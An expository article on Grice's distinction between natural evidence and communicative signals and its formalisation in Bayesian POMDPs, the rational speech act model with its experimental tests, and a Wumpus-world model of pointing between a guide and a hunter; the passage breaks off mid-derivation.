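# Evidence or signal: Gricean communicative intention and how AI agents interpret a partner's cues

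## Grice's distinction between evidence and communication

A communicative intention is the intention to produce an effect in someone by getting that person to recognise the intention. The notion comes from *Meaning* (1957), an article by the British philosopher Paul Grice, and has become a common starting point for theories of communication in philosophy, linguistics and psychology. Some AI researchers also use it because it separates two ways an agent can learn from an observation, which is anything that reaches it through its senses or inputs. The agent can treat the observation as evidence and infer what caused it. Or it can treat the observation as a signal, which a partner (the signaler) produced or drew attention to so that the agent (the receiver) would recognise what the partner intends.

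Jiang, Stacy and colleagues (2021), in *Individual vs. Joint Perception*, give an example in which the two readings lead to different conclusions. As two hunters walk through a forest, the younger one sees a broken branch, thinks it has nothing to do with the hunt and is about to move on. The older one catches his attention and points at it. The younger hunter immediately concludes that their prey broke the branch and is nearby.

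The younger man has seen nothing new except the older hunter's outstretched arm, which has no physical connection with prey. The branch looks the same as it did a moment ago, and the older hunter has neither turned it over to show a tooth mark nor spoken. Yet the younger man now believes something new, and he seems to be right to believe it. Grice's article provides terms for describing what changed.

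### Two senses of "mean"

Grice argues that the verb "mean" has a natural sense and a non-natural sense. We use the natural sense when we say that spots on a patient's skin mean measles, or that "the recent budget means that we shall have a hard year". An example of the non-natural sense is saying that three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full.

Grice's main test is whether "x means that p" entails p. It is a contradiction to say that the spots meant measles but the patient did not have measles. Without measles, the spots never meant measles, and a doctor who thought they did was wrong about what they meant. But a passenger can say without contradiction that the three rings of the bell mean that the bus is full, and that the conductor has made a mistake because the bus is half empty. The rings still meant that the bus was full, even though it was not.

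The two kinds of meaning differ in other ways too. The sentence about the bell implies that somebody, namely the conductor, meant something by the rings, or at least should have, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots. The meaning of the rings can be put in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), but the meaning of the spots cannot. A speaker can also rephrase the claim about the spots as "the fact that he had those spots meant that he had measles," but rephrasing the claim about the bell this way produces a different claim. The fact that the bell has rung three times may well mean, in the natural sense, that the bus is full, for instance because this conductor never makes mistakes. Grice allows that the original and rephrased claims about the bell can both be true. The same ringing can therefore be both evidence that the bus is full and a message that it is, so the distinction does not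 divide objects into two classes.

An older distinction contrasted natural signs with conventional ones. Grice thought his own was better, partly because some gestures mean something without relying on a convention in the ordinary sense. The hunters likewise need no prior agreement that pointing at a branch stands for prey.

Grice argues that non-natural meaning is more than a learned association. The philosopher C. L. Stevenson had proposed, roughly, that a sign has meaning if it tends to produce some attitude in an audience and tends to come from that attitude in a speaker, with both tendencies resulting from conditioning. Grice's counterexample is putting on a tail coat. People tend to do this when they think they are about to go to a dance, and onlookers tend to conclude that they are. Both tendencies are learned, but putting on a tail coat does not mean that one is going dancing in the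 sense in which the bell means something. Stevenson can add that the conditioning must come from using the sign in communication, but then his account is circular, because communication is what it was supposed to explain. His account also covers only what a sign standardly means, not what one person means on one occasion, so it cannot explain how the older hunter could mean something by pointing at a branch even if he had never done so before.

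### The cases behind the definition

Grice starts from the single occasion and looks for the intention that makes an act meaningful. He uses "utterance" for anything that might mean something, including gestures and drawings. He argues that a person can try to make an audience believe something without meaning it. In his example, someone leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will believe B did it. The plan may well succeed, but neither the handkerchief nor the act of leaving it means, in the non-natural sense, that B is the murderer. The Open University's *Language and thought*, a philosophy course that works through the article, adds an example with speech-like sounds. Someone hides in a bedroom cupboard at night and produces Russian-sounding nonsense so that the owner will believe the ghost of a Russian émigré haunts the house. These sounds also mean nothing,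 in Russian or otherwise.

Both tricksters lack openness. Their plans work only if the victim does not know what they intend. So the utterer must also intend the audience to recognise his intention.

This is still too broad, as Grice shows with Herod, who presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a charger. Herod intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt he also intends her to recognize that intention. Grice gives two similar cases: a child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is, and a man leaves the china his daughter has broken where his wife will find it. Grice does not count any of these acts as meaning, even when they are done openly. He distinguishes "deliberately and openly letting someone know" from "telling". Salome believes that John is dead because she sees his head, and she would believe it even if she did not recognize Herod's intention.

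To show when recognizing an intention makes no difference, Grice compares two ways of informing a Mr. X about his wife. He either shows Mr. X a photograph of Mr. Y "displaying undue familiarity" to her, or draws the same scene and shows him the drawing. The photograph would make Mr. X suspicious even if he came across it by accident in his own room, and the person showing it knows this. The drawing gives him no reason to think worse of anyone unless he takes it as an attempt to inform him, since it might otherwise be a doodle or a work of art. Grice therefore also requires that recognition of the intention play a part in producing the belief, and that the utterer not regard the belief as certain to arise whether or not the intention is recognized.

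Grice argues that a deliberate frown can mean that a man is displeased, because the onlooker's conclusion depends on recognising what the frown is for. The case looks like a counterexample because the frown seems to mean something, yet recognising the intention appears to make no difference. A spontaneous frown, which is a natural sign of displeasure, would lead the onlooker to the same conclusion. Grice answers that the right comparison is with a case where everything else is the same, including the onlooker's knowledge that the frown is deliberate, but the onlooker does not recognise its purpose. An onlooker who cannot tell why the man is frowning on purpose (perhaps he is rehearsing a part) has little reason to think him displeased.

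The same reasoning covers attempts to get people to do things. A policeman can stop a car by standing in its way or by waving. If he stands in its way, the driver brakes as he would for any obstacle. The wave stops the car only because the driver sees that the policeman wants him to stop. Grice also imagines trying to get a greedy visitor out of his room. Throwing a pound note out of the window means nothing, because Grice doesn't intend the visitor's recognition of his purpose to help get him out. Pointing to the door does mean something, and so might a little push, if it works by showing the visitor what Grice wants rather than by force.

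Grice also requires that recognising the speaker's intention give the audience a reason to respond, not merely cause the response. This restriction matters when the audience is a machine. The response must be something in the audience's control, such as accepting a belief or deciding to stop a car. Suppose a man automatically blushes whenever he recognises a certain grunt and, with it, the grunter's intention to make him blush. Grice denies that the grunt means anything, because recognising the intention causes the blush without being the man's reason for it.

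His own summary in 1957 packed all this into a single clause about an intention that works by means of its own recognition. Neale (1992), in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, traces the form that most later writers use to Grice's lectures of 1967, where he unpacked the clause along lines that the philosopher Peter Strawson had suggested. For the case of informing someone, it runs as follows. By doing x, a signaler means that p if and only if, for some audience, she does x intending

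1. that the audience believe that p;
2. that the audience recognise that she intends this;
3. that this recognition be part of the audience's reason for believing that p.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates the three parts with a man who has stopped his car at an intersection at night. The driver of an oncoming car flashes her headlights at him. He wonders why, decides that she must want him to believe his lights are off, reasons that she would not want this unless they were off, and concludes that they are. Grice called the three parts together an "M-intention", but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication*, "communicative intention" became the usual name.

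Philosophers have challenged every part of this definition, especially the requirement that recognition serve as a reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intuitions about the photograph may be less clear than Grice supposed, and reminders pose a further problem. In one example, a man cannot recall a woman's name, and a friend holds up a rose. Seeing the flower is enough to remind him of "Rose", so his recognition of the friend's purpose plays no part in his remembering, yet the friend does seem to have communicated the name. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer proposed dropping the requirement in response to cases of this kind. Grice also wrote before people commonly manipulated photographs, according to the Open University course. If Mr. X knows how easily pictures can be faked, he has to think about who is showing him this one and why, which makes the photograph more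 like the drawing than it was in 1957.

These objections bear on whether the word "meant" fits Herod, or the friend with the rose. They are much weaker against using the requirement to sort observations by what a receiver must do with them. Salome could learn that John is dead even if she were unable to recognize other people's intentions, whereas someone with the same inability would get nothing from the drawing.

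### Would the effect survive?

The definition yields a practical test: would the effect survive if the audience did not recognize the intention but everything else stayed the same? It would survive with the head, the photograph and the handkerchief, and recognition would ruin the handkerchief's effect. With the drawing, the deliberate frown and the policeman's wave, the effect would disappear or weaken.

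The branch seems to be the same kind of case as the photograph. It is a physical trace that the older hunter did not make. It naturally means that an animal passed if an animal broke it, but not if the wind did, whatever the hunters think. A better tracker walking alone might have read it correctly. By pointing, the older hunter seems only to be openly letting his companion see something, as Herod did.

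Mr. X would have been suspicious even if he had come across the photograph by accident, but the younger hunter dismissed the branch when he came across it that way. He took it as significant only once he recognized that the old man wanted him to notice it. He can now reason roughly as follows: the old man wants me to notice that branch; we are here to hunt; he knows this forest better than I do; he would not stop me for a branch that the wind brought down; so it was not the wind.

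The pointing may only have made the young man look again, notice that the break was fresh, and work out the rest from the wood alone. In that case the pointing arm was like the rose, and recognising his partner's intention played no part in his conclusion. To test this, we can imagine that a bird flying up beside the branch made him look a second time instead. If he would then think of prey, drawing his attention was enough, but if he would shrug again, he needed the partner. The second seems more likely in the story as Jiang and colleagues tell it, since he had already seen the branch and judged it irrelevant. Real cases will often be mixed, which the definition allows because it requires only that recognition be *part* of the reason.

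The younger hunter has to recognise what the older man means by pointing, as well as that he is pointing on purpose. If he thinks the older man is warning him that he might trip over the branch, he won't draw the conclusion about prey, even though he sees the same arm and branch and knows the gesture is deliberate. Jiang and colleagues call pointing "overloaded" because the same gesture has many possible interpretations, and only the context settles which one is right.

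Near the end of his article, Grice briefly discusses how a receiver works out what a person intends. He says we ask which intention would fit a purpose the person obviously has, so we assume that a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. He adds that we interpret non-linguistic behaviour in the same way, such as when we judge why a man who has just put a cigarette in his mouth is reaching into his pocket. His later maxims of conversation developed this appeal to relevance much further. If he is right, a system that can already infer people's goals from their behaviour has a good part of what it needs to interpret their signals. It would still have to recognise when a person's goal is to affect what the system itself believes.

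### Belief, likelihood and Bayes' rule

AI researchers usually model the decisions of an agent that cannot see everything as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in some state *s*, such as "prey is near". The agent does not know which state is true, so it keeps a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* (2025) gives a small example. Three monsters are hidden among 23 map tiles. There are 1,771 possible arrangements, and a player who knows nothing gives each the same probability. Once a helper points out one monster's tile, 231 arrangements remain. Unlike the player's own moves, which change his position on the map, the helper's pointing changes only his belief.

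In general an agent revises its belief with Bayes' rule. When an observation *o* arrives in a world that is standing still, the rule is

*b*′(*s*) ∝ *P*(*o* | *s*) × *b*(*s*)

The new belief in each state is proportional to the old belief multiplied by *P*(*o* | *s*), the likelihood: how probable the observation would be if *s* were the true state. (If the agent has just acted, it first works out how its action may have changed the state, and then applies the same correction.)

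Invented figures can illustrate how the rule applies to the branch. Suppose the younger hunter initially gives a probability of 0.20 to prey being near. Branches break in the wind as well as under animals, so he would expect to find a broken one here with probability 0.6 if prey is near and 0.5 if it is not. Multiplying gives 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12 for "near" and 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 for "not near". Dividing 0.12 by the total, 0.52, gives a new probability of about 0.23 that prey is near. An observation that is almost as likely either way hardly changes a belief, so he was right to walk on. A second look at the same branch would not change his belief at all.

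Then the older hunter points. Suppose he knows whether prey is near, and would point at such a branch with probability 0.9 if it is and 0.05 if it is not. The same multiplication raises the younger man's belief from 0.23 to about 0.84.

Both steps use Bayes' rule, but the likelihoods 0.6 and 0.5 describe wood, wind and animals, while 0.9 and 0.05 describe what a man would decide to do. Jiang and colleagues build this difference into their model. They write that an ordinary POMDP agent treats an observation only as a product of its own interaction with the environment, even when a second agent is present. It does not consider that someone may be referring to the observation in order to communicate. Their receiver that understands pointing replaces the physical likelihood with *P*_Sig(*u* | *s*), the probability that the signaler would choose the signal *u* if the state were *s*.

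The tail coat example shows that the formula can be applied to a cue without treating it as communication. A hunter could arrive at 0.9 and 0.05 by keeping a tally of past mornings, when there was usually prey if the old man raised his arm and usually none if he didn't. The raised arm would then be evidence of prey in the same way that the coat is evidence of a dance. But the tally doesn't help when the old man points at something he has never pointed at before, such as a patch of still water. The hunter can still work out a likelihood in that case by considering why his companion would choose to point at it here and now.

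Assumptions like Grice's could also speed up learning by letting an agent infer cause and effect correctly from fewer examples. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) describes research that compares an agent learning alone from physical evidence, an agent imitating goal-directed demonstrations, and an agent learning from communicated actions. To benefit, though, an agent has to apply those assumptions to the right observations. It will make mistakes if it reads intentions into every broken branch or into none. When a partner is present, the agent has to decide whether the likelihood describes a physical process or the partner's choice before it can update its belief.

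## How Gricean pragmatics became a calculation

A receiver who treats an observation as a partner's choice needs a likelihood for that choice, and the hunters' 0.9 and 0.05 were made up. A way of calculating such figures came out of pragmatics, the study of how people understand more than the literal content of what others say. It draws more on *Logic and Conversation*, a lecture Grice published in 1975, than on his 1957 definition of meaning. In the lecture, Grice assumes that someone is talking to us and asks what we may conclude from her choice of words.

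### The maxims and the principle of relevance

Grice's answer rests on a cooperative principle: people in a conversation normally contribute what its accepted purpose requires. He sorts the details into four groups of maxims. A speaker follows Quantity by giving as much information as the exchange needs and no more, Quality by trying to say what is true, Relation by being relevant, and Manner by being clear, brief and orderly. In his account, hearers assume that speakers cooperate in this way, which lets speakers leave things out.

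The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Optimality-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to Implicature* (2006) gives one of Grice's examples. From "John or Mary came" we gather that they did not both come. Grice thought the hearer infers this, because a cooperative speaker who knew that both had come would have said "and". He denied that it is part of the meaning of "or". He called such a conclusion a conversational implicature. To reach it, the hearer has to consider what the speaker could have said but didn't, and the formal models adopted this part of his theory.

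Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, in *Relevance* (1986), replaced Grice's maxims with the single principle that every utterance carries a presumption of being as relevant as the speaker's abilities and preferences allow. An utterance is relevant to the extent that the hearer can draw worthwhile conclusions from it with little effort. Critics objected that nobody can measure relevance in this sense. Later models kept the trade-off between benefit and effort but used a measurable quantity for each.

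### Signalling games

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used game theory to give another formal account of meaning. He describes the sexton of a Boston church, who sees whether British troops are coming by land or by sea and hangs one lantern or two. Paul Revere sees the lanterns and warns the countryside. Both men want the warning to be right. If the sexton hangs one lantern for land and two for sea, and Revere reads them that way, neither can do better by changing his own rule alone. Game theorists call such a pair of rules an equilibrium. On Lewis's account, the equilibrium gives one lantern its meaning, though the reverse code would have worked equally well.

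Revere does not need to recognise the sexton's intentions. Each man only has to expect the other to follow his rule, and Revere could have learned the sexton's rule by keeping a tally. Lewis argued that people who follow such a convention will normally have the intentions Grice described, but the equilibrium would hold without those intentions.

Robert Stalnaker, in *Saying and Meaning, Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2006), put Grice's definition into game-theoretic terms. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it does not by itself change what anyone gains or loses. Such a message can affect the receiver's actions only by changing his beliefs, and he has little reason to believe it unless he considers why the sender would want him to. This is close to Grice's requirement that recognising the speaker's intention be part of the audience's reason for believing.

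The message therefore has to be credible. *iterated beer response* (2008), a blog post about a talk by the linguist Michael Franke, describes a credible message as, roughly, one the speaker would want you to believe only if it were true. "I owe you money" is credible, but "You owe me money" is not, because the speaker would be happy for you to believe it whether or not it was true.

When several codes would work equally well in a signalling game, a newcomer who knows the players are in equilibrium still cannot tell which code they use. The rational speech act model, or RSA, avoids this problem by starting from literal meanings that speaker and listener already share. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) contrasts the two approaches using the words "some" and "all". In the signalling game, using "some" to mean "some but not all" is the arrangement that works best for both players. In RSA,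 the listener reaches the same reading step by step, by reasoning about a speaker who is reasoning about a listener.

### The rational speech act model

In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) introduced the model with a simple game. A speaker and a listener see the same few objects. The speaker has one in mind, the referent *r*, and says a single word *w*. The listener has to work out which object she means.

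The model has three layers. At the bottom is a literal listener, who rules out every object the word is false of and treats the rest as equally likely. If |*w*| is the number of objects that the word fits, then

*L*₀(*r* | *w*) = 1/|*w*| if *w* is true of *r*, and 0 otherwise.

The speaker imagines this literal listener and prefers words that would lead him to the right object at little cost to her:

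*S*(*w* | *r*) ∝ exp(α × [log *L*₀(*r* | *w*) − *C*(*w*)])

The logarithm measures how informative the word is about the referent, and *C*(*w*) is the cost of saying it. This way of turning scores into probabilities is called a softmax. α represents the speaker's rationality. At α = 0 she picks at random among the true words, and as α grows she settles on the best one.

The pragmatic listener then works backwards from the word to the speaker's reason for choosing it:

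*L*(*r* | *w*) ∝ *S*(*w* | *r*) × *P*(*r*)

This is Bayes' rule again, with the speaker's choice as the likelihood. *P*(*r*) is the listener's prior, which is how likely he thought she was, before she spoke, to mention that object.

Most of Grice's maxims have a counterpart here. Quality corresponds to the ban on false words, Quantity to the informativeness term, and the brevity part of Manner to the cost term. Relation has no term of its own; the modeller decides in advance what is relevant by listing the objects and the words.

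Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may say "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The literal listener responds to each word as follows.

| Word | Blue square | Blue circle | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| "circle" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Frank and Goodman set α to 1 and treat all words as equally costly. The exponential then cancels the logarithm, so the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the literal listener's probability for her referent. If she means the blue circle, "blue" scores 1/2 and "circle" scores 1. Dividing each score by their total, 3/2, gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" both score 1/2, so she is equally likely to say either. The same calculation for the green square completes the table, in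 which each column adds up to 1.

| Word | To mean the blue square | To mean the blue circle | To mean the green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| "square" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| "circle" | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |

Now the listener hears "blue". If he started with a prior of 1/3 for each object, he multiplies along the top row:

- blue square: 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6
- blue circle: 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9
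- green square: 0 × 1/3 = 0

The total is 5/18. Dividing by it gives 3/5 for the blue square and 2/5 for the blue circle. The literal listener was split 50/50, but the pragmatic listener favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

The shift is modest because a speaker with α = 1 is only loosely rational. With α = 4, the listener's confidence in the square rises to about 89 per cent. The prior matters as much. If the listener had thought the circle twice as likely to come up as either square, he would favour the circle by 57 to 43 in the original calculation, even though his reasoning about the speaker would be the same.

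The calculation for "some" and "all" needs only two words and two states, one in which all the students passed and one in which only some did. "All" is true only in the first state, while "some" is true in both. A speaker with α = 1 says "some" a third of the time if she knows that all passed, and always says it if she knows that only some did. With equal priors, a listener who hears "some" therefore infers odds of 3 to 1 that not all passed.

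### How well the model predicts people

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online, each of whom judged a single set of three objects. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group heard a word and spread their bets over the objects the speaker might mean. To measure the prior, the researchers told a third group that the speaker had used a word unfamiliar to them, and asked which object she was talking about. The model's predictions correlated with the first group's bets at 0.98 and with the second group's at 0.99. The second correlation fell to 0.87 when Frank and Goodman excluded cases where the model predicted 0 or 100 per cent.

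The correlations that made RSA famous are weaker evidence for its central idea than they look. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) re-examined the original materials and found that only about 17 per cent of the items let a listener identify the referent by reasoning about the speaker. In roughly a third, the word fitted just one object, and in another 40 per cent, no reasoning could have identified the referent. A listener who knew only the literal meanings and the prior would have done well on most of the test.

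They therefore ran the game again and compared RSA with such a literal listener. In their first experiment, with 3,374 participants, the literal listener's predictions correlated with listeners' choices at 0.89 and RSA's at 0.87. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlations were 0.61 for the literal listener and 0.52 for RSA.

The most important items used a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, which have the same structure as the blue square, blue circle and green square. RSA with equal priors predicts that listeners will choose the blue boot 60 per cent of the time, whether they hear "blue" or "boot". In three successive experiments, they chose it 49, 64 and 61 per cent of the time after "blue", but only 46, 45 and 37 per cent of the time after "boot". The third experiment added a story about disarming a bomb to make people try harder.

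The speakers, by contrast, behaved much as RSA assumes. They said "blue" for the blue boot 32 per cent of the time and for the blue mitt only 6 per cent. They said "boot" for the blue boot 68 per cent of the time and for the green boot 10 per cent. A listener who knew those frequencies and had no favourite object would be 84 per cent sure of the blue boot after "blue" and 87 per cent sure after "boot". Most listeners made little use of the information in the speakers' choices. However, the participants were strangers playing a single round on a web page, which gave them little reason to think hard about each other.

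Averages also hide large differences in interpretation, both between people and depending on who they think their partner is. In *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) told some participants that a message came from an adult and others that it came from a four-year-old. The message was "red", and the candidates included a red square and a red triangle. Since the sender had a message for "triangle" but none for "square", a listener who considers what else the sender could have said should favour the square. Participants divided 100 points among the objects, giving the square an average of 70.8 if they believed the sender was an adult and 57.3 if they believed it was a child. A follow-up with 160 people found a smaller effect in the same direction.

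To explain the difference, Mayn and her co-authors give the RSA listener a weight, λ, for how likely the speaker is to choose the best message rather than any true one. The listener assigns the square a probability of 1 when λ = 1, and still two thirds when λ = 0, because a careless sender who means the square can only say "red", while one who means the triangle says "red" half the time. The average of 57.3 is below that minimum, so some participants cannot have been weighing the alternatives. In the child condition, 23 of the 39 people explained their answer as a guess, and only 6 described reasoning about what else the child could have sent, compared with 17 of 40 in the adult condition. In her doctoral dissertation, Mayn links success in these games to logical reasoning and theory of mind, but finds no link to working memory.

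### Gestures in place of words

RSA can also model signals other than words. In *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, Bohn and Frank (2025) tested whether people draw the same kind of inference from gestures, in six online experiments with 231 American adults. A cartoon animal stands between two tables. One holds an object A, and the other holds another A and an object B. The animal turns to the table with two objects and asks for a "dax". If it wanted an A, it could have turned to the table with only an A, so it probably wants B.

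The arithmetic is the same as for "some" and "all". With α = 1 and equal priors, RSA gives B a probability of 75 per cent. In the first experiment, participants chose B 80 per cent of the time when the animal looked and spoke, 77 per cent when it only pointed, and 81 per cent when it only looked. A replication in which each person saw only one kind of request gave nearly the same results.

People also took account of what the animal knew. In one experiment, choices of B fell from 67 per cent in the ordinary condition to 51 per cent when a barrier hid the table with the single object, and to 45 per cent when that object appeared only after the request.

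In the last three experiments the animal always spoke its request, but sometimes it had turned towards the table for another reason. When a tornado had spun it round, participants chose B 53 per cent of the time, which is about chance, compared with 80 per cent when it had turned by itself. They chose B 64 per cent of the time when it had turned because another animal said "hi", compared with 75 per cent when it had turned by itself. With a ringing bell, the figures were 59 and 74 per cent. Only the tornado difference was statistically reliable.

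Bohn and Frank conclude that listeners consider whether a speaker produced a gesture intentionally. The tornado result supports this, but it does not separate intentional movement from communicative movement. An animal that turns to see who said "hi" turns on purpose but does not mean to tell the participant anything, and the evidence from that case was inconclusive. Participants in the first experiments also did not have to work out that a silent look was a request, because a caption above the animal asked them to give it the toy it wanted.

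### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work drops some of the model's simplifying assumptions. In the standard model, the literal listener assigns zero probability to any object that a word is false of, so the speaker never uses the word for that object and the pragmatic listener never considers that interpretation. The model therefore cannot interpret a friend's "lovely weather" in a storm as meaning that the weather is awful. *(RSA)^2* (2025) proves that the standard model has this limitation in general, and has the listener also infer the speaker's rhetorical strategy, such as irony.

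*A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) replaces the literal listener with one who may mishear, an idea that comes from work by Leon Bergen and Goodman in 2015. The speaker weighs the effort of a fuller utterance against the risk that her partner will misunderstand a shorter one. In the new model, each agent also uses the same probabilities for speaking as for understanding.

Classical RSA models a single utterance in a fixed situation. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), which studies how people understand alerts in a time-critical task, uses a dynamic version that plans a series of messages as the situation changes. This planner omits what the listener is predicted to infer, so it depends on the listener making those inferences and continuing to do so as the situation changes. The results of Sikos and colleagues give some reason to doubt that listeners always will.

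The assumption of a cooperative speaker has drawn more fundamental criticism. Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues (2025), in *Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, point out that a listener who reasons pragmatically may misinterpret a speaker who did not choose her words that way. A speaker may also want to mislead the listener. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) calls cooperation the framework's most limiting idealisation, crediting that judgement to Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller, and adds a variable for whether the speaker is honest or deceptive. *Looking forward* (2025), a survey of linguistic theory, reports that RSA simulations reproduce a wide range of pragmatic phenomena, though the models do not capture all of them elegantly.

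### Choice without recognition

RSA is a good formal version of Grice's 1975 account of cooperative choice, but a much less complete version of his 1957 definition. Before the listener can use *S*(*w* | *r*) as a likelihood, he must assume that a speaker produced the word, picked it from a known list, and did so to inform a listener. He has no competing hypothesis in which she was reading aloud or talking in her sleep. He therefore assumes that she means something and infers only which object she means. An eavesdropper who knew what game she was playing could do the same calculation and also arrive at 60/40.

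The speaker in the model is even further from Grice's definition. She chooses the word that would guide a literal listener, who does not think about her intentions. She wants him to form the right belief, but she does not intend him to recognise that she wants this, or to treat it as a reason. When the pragmatic listener favours the blue square, he draws a conclusion she did not plan on. Adding a speaker who says "blue" because she expects the listener to reason about her choice would bring the model closer to Grice's definition. But she would still succeed whenever he picked the right object, whether or not he recognised that she wanted him to.

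Some theorists think a formal account can do without Grice's nested intentions. Prashant Parikh, in *Language and Strategic Inference*, argues that a simple intention to communicate is enough if the interaction is common knowledge between the communicators, so that they are playing a game in the technical sense. This common knowledge then meets the requirement of openness. Benz, in *Outline of the Foundations for a Theory of Implicatures*, departs further from Grice by defining implicatures in terms of natural information, the kind that spots carry about measles. A listener who knows how speakers choose their words can then read an utterance as he would read a symptom.

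Assuming that a cue is a deliberate signal does little harm with words, since people rarely say "blue" by accident. The assumption is riskier with gestures and glances, which, as Bohn and Frank note, are more often by-products of other actions. Jiang and colleagues kept it when they extended RSA to pointing. In their model, both agents assume from the start that whatever one points out must be relevant to the other.

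## A model in which pointing is a signal

A hunter who assumes that his partner points only at what matters can learn from a gesture even when it shows him nothing new. Jiang and colleagues measured how much this assumption helps in a version of the Wumpus world, a standard exercise in AI textbooks. A hunter searches a small map for a monster, the Wumpus, which he cannot see but can sometimes smell. Jiang and colleagues added a guide who sees the whole map but can only point, or not point, at a stench the hunter has already smelled. The guide corresponds to the older hunter, and the stench to the broken branch.

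The group published a follow-up, *What is the Point?*, in 2022. The lead author's doctoral dissertation, *A Relevance-based Decision-making Model of Human Sparse, Overloaded, and Indirect Communication* (Jiang, 2024), expands on both studies and revises parts of the model.

### A hunter who ignores his partner

In the 2021 game, the hunter starts in a corner and can step up or to the right. The Wumpus stands still in one of three tiles.

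| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | Wumpus? | | |
| Row 1 | hunter can stand here | Wumpus? | |
| Row 0 | start | hunter can stand here | Wumpus? |

On a tile next to the Wumpus, the hunter smells a stench with probability 0.85. On any other tile, he smells one with probability 0.15. He has one arrow, which he can shoot up or to the right. He gains 100 points for a hit and loses 100 for a miss, and either one ends the game. He also loses a few points for each step.

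The baseline hunter is an ordinary POMDP agent. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, he updates his belief *b* with the full version of Bayes' rule for a world that can change:

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ *P*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum accounts for any changes the action may have caused. The Wumpus never moves, so here the sum only tracks the hunter's own position.

Suppose he steps up to tile (0,1), meaning column 0 and row 1, and smells a stench. A Wumpus directly above him or to his right would produce a stench with probability 0.85, and a Wumpus in the far corner at (2,0) would produce one with probability 0.15. If he thought the Wumpus was equally likely to be in each of the three places beforehand, his belief changes as follows.

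| Wumpus at | Before | After one stench | After a second stench |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,2), above him | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| (1,1), to his right | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| (2,0), far corner | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The second stench nearly rules out the far corner but doesn't help him tell which of the other two tiles holds the Wumpus, and more stenches like it wouldn't either. Shooting an arrow at either tile loses about 8 points on average after one stench and between 1 and 2 points after two. To tell the tiles apart, he has to walk two steps to (1,0), which is next to (1,1) but not to (0,2).

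Now suppose, using invented figures, that a guide who knows where the Wumpus is would point at this stench with probability 0.8 if the Wumpus is above him, 0.2 if it is to his right and 0.5 if it is in the far corner. If she points after the first stench, he multiplies his probabilities for the three positions, 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08, by these figures and rescales to get about 0.74, 0.18 and 0.08. Shooting upwards now gains him about 47 points on average. If he knows how likely she is to point in each case, her silence would also change his probabilities, to about 0.18, 0.74 and 0.08.

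The hunter needs some reason to expect the guide to behave this way. Convention doesn't give him one, since pointing at a stench has no fixed meaning that separates "above" from "to the right". Jiang and colleagues call pointing *indirect* as well as overloaded, because what someone points at can be far removed from what she means. Wittgenstein illustrated the overloading by asking his readers to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, its colour and its number. Pointing can be indirect even when the object is clear. *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* gives the example of a chef who points at the cookware cabinet. The sous-chef will probably fetch a knife if they are making a salad and a mixer if they are making a soufflé.

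### Helping someone who is mistaken

Jiang and colleagues start from the guide's motive to predict when she will point. She wants to help someone whose beliefs are less accurate than hers. They draw on a contrast between David Hume's and Adam Smith's ideas of empathy. Hume thought empathising with someone meant sharing his state of mind, whereas Smith thought it meant imagining yourself in his situation while keeping your own view of it. Suppose a friend is excited about singing in a talent show, but you know he sings badly. Hume's kind of empathy would make you excited too, while Smith's would make you worry and perhaps try to talk him out of it.

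Developmental psychologists call the resulting behaviour paternalistic helping, and Jiang and colleagues also call it "Smithian" helping. The helper does what she thinks is good for the other person, even if he wants something else. Children do this too. In a 2016 experiment by Martin, Lin and Olson, one child preferred chocolate to fruit snacks but would be sick after eating chocolate. Most of the children who were asked for the chocolate offered the fruit snacks instead.

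A paternalistic helper has to predict what the other person will do from his belief and judge the result by her own. The classic test of whether children understand false beliefs requires only the prediction. The older hunter in the forest has to do both. He expects the younger man to walk on, because the younger man thinks the wind broke the branch, and he considers this a mistake because he knows that prey is near.

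### From the guide's motive to the hunter's inference

The model expresses this kind of helping as a likelihood. Let *h* be the hunter's belief, *g* the guide's, and *EU*(*a* | *b*) the average reward that action *a* would bring if belief *b* were correct.

1. The guide predicts that the hunter will take the action that looks best to him, *a*(*h*), which is the action with the highest *EU*(*a* | *h*). (The 2021 version averages over the actions he might take.)
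2. She evaluates that action by her own belief: *V*(*h* | *g*) = *EU*(*a*(*h*) | *g*).
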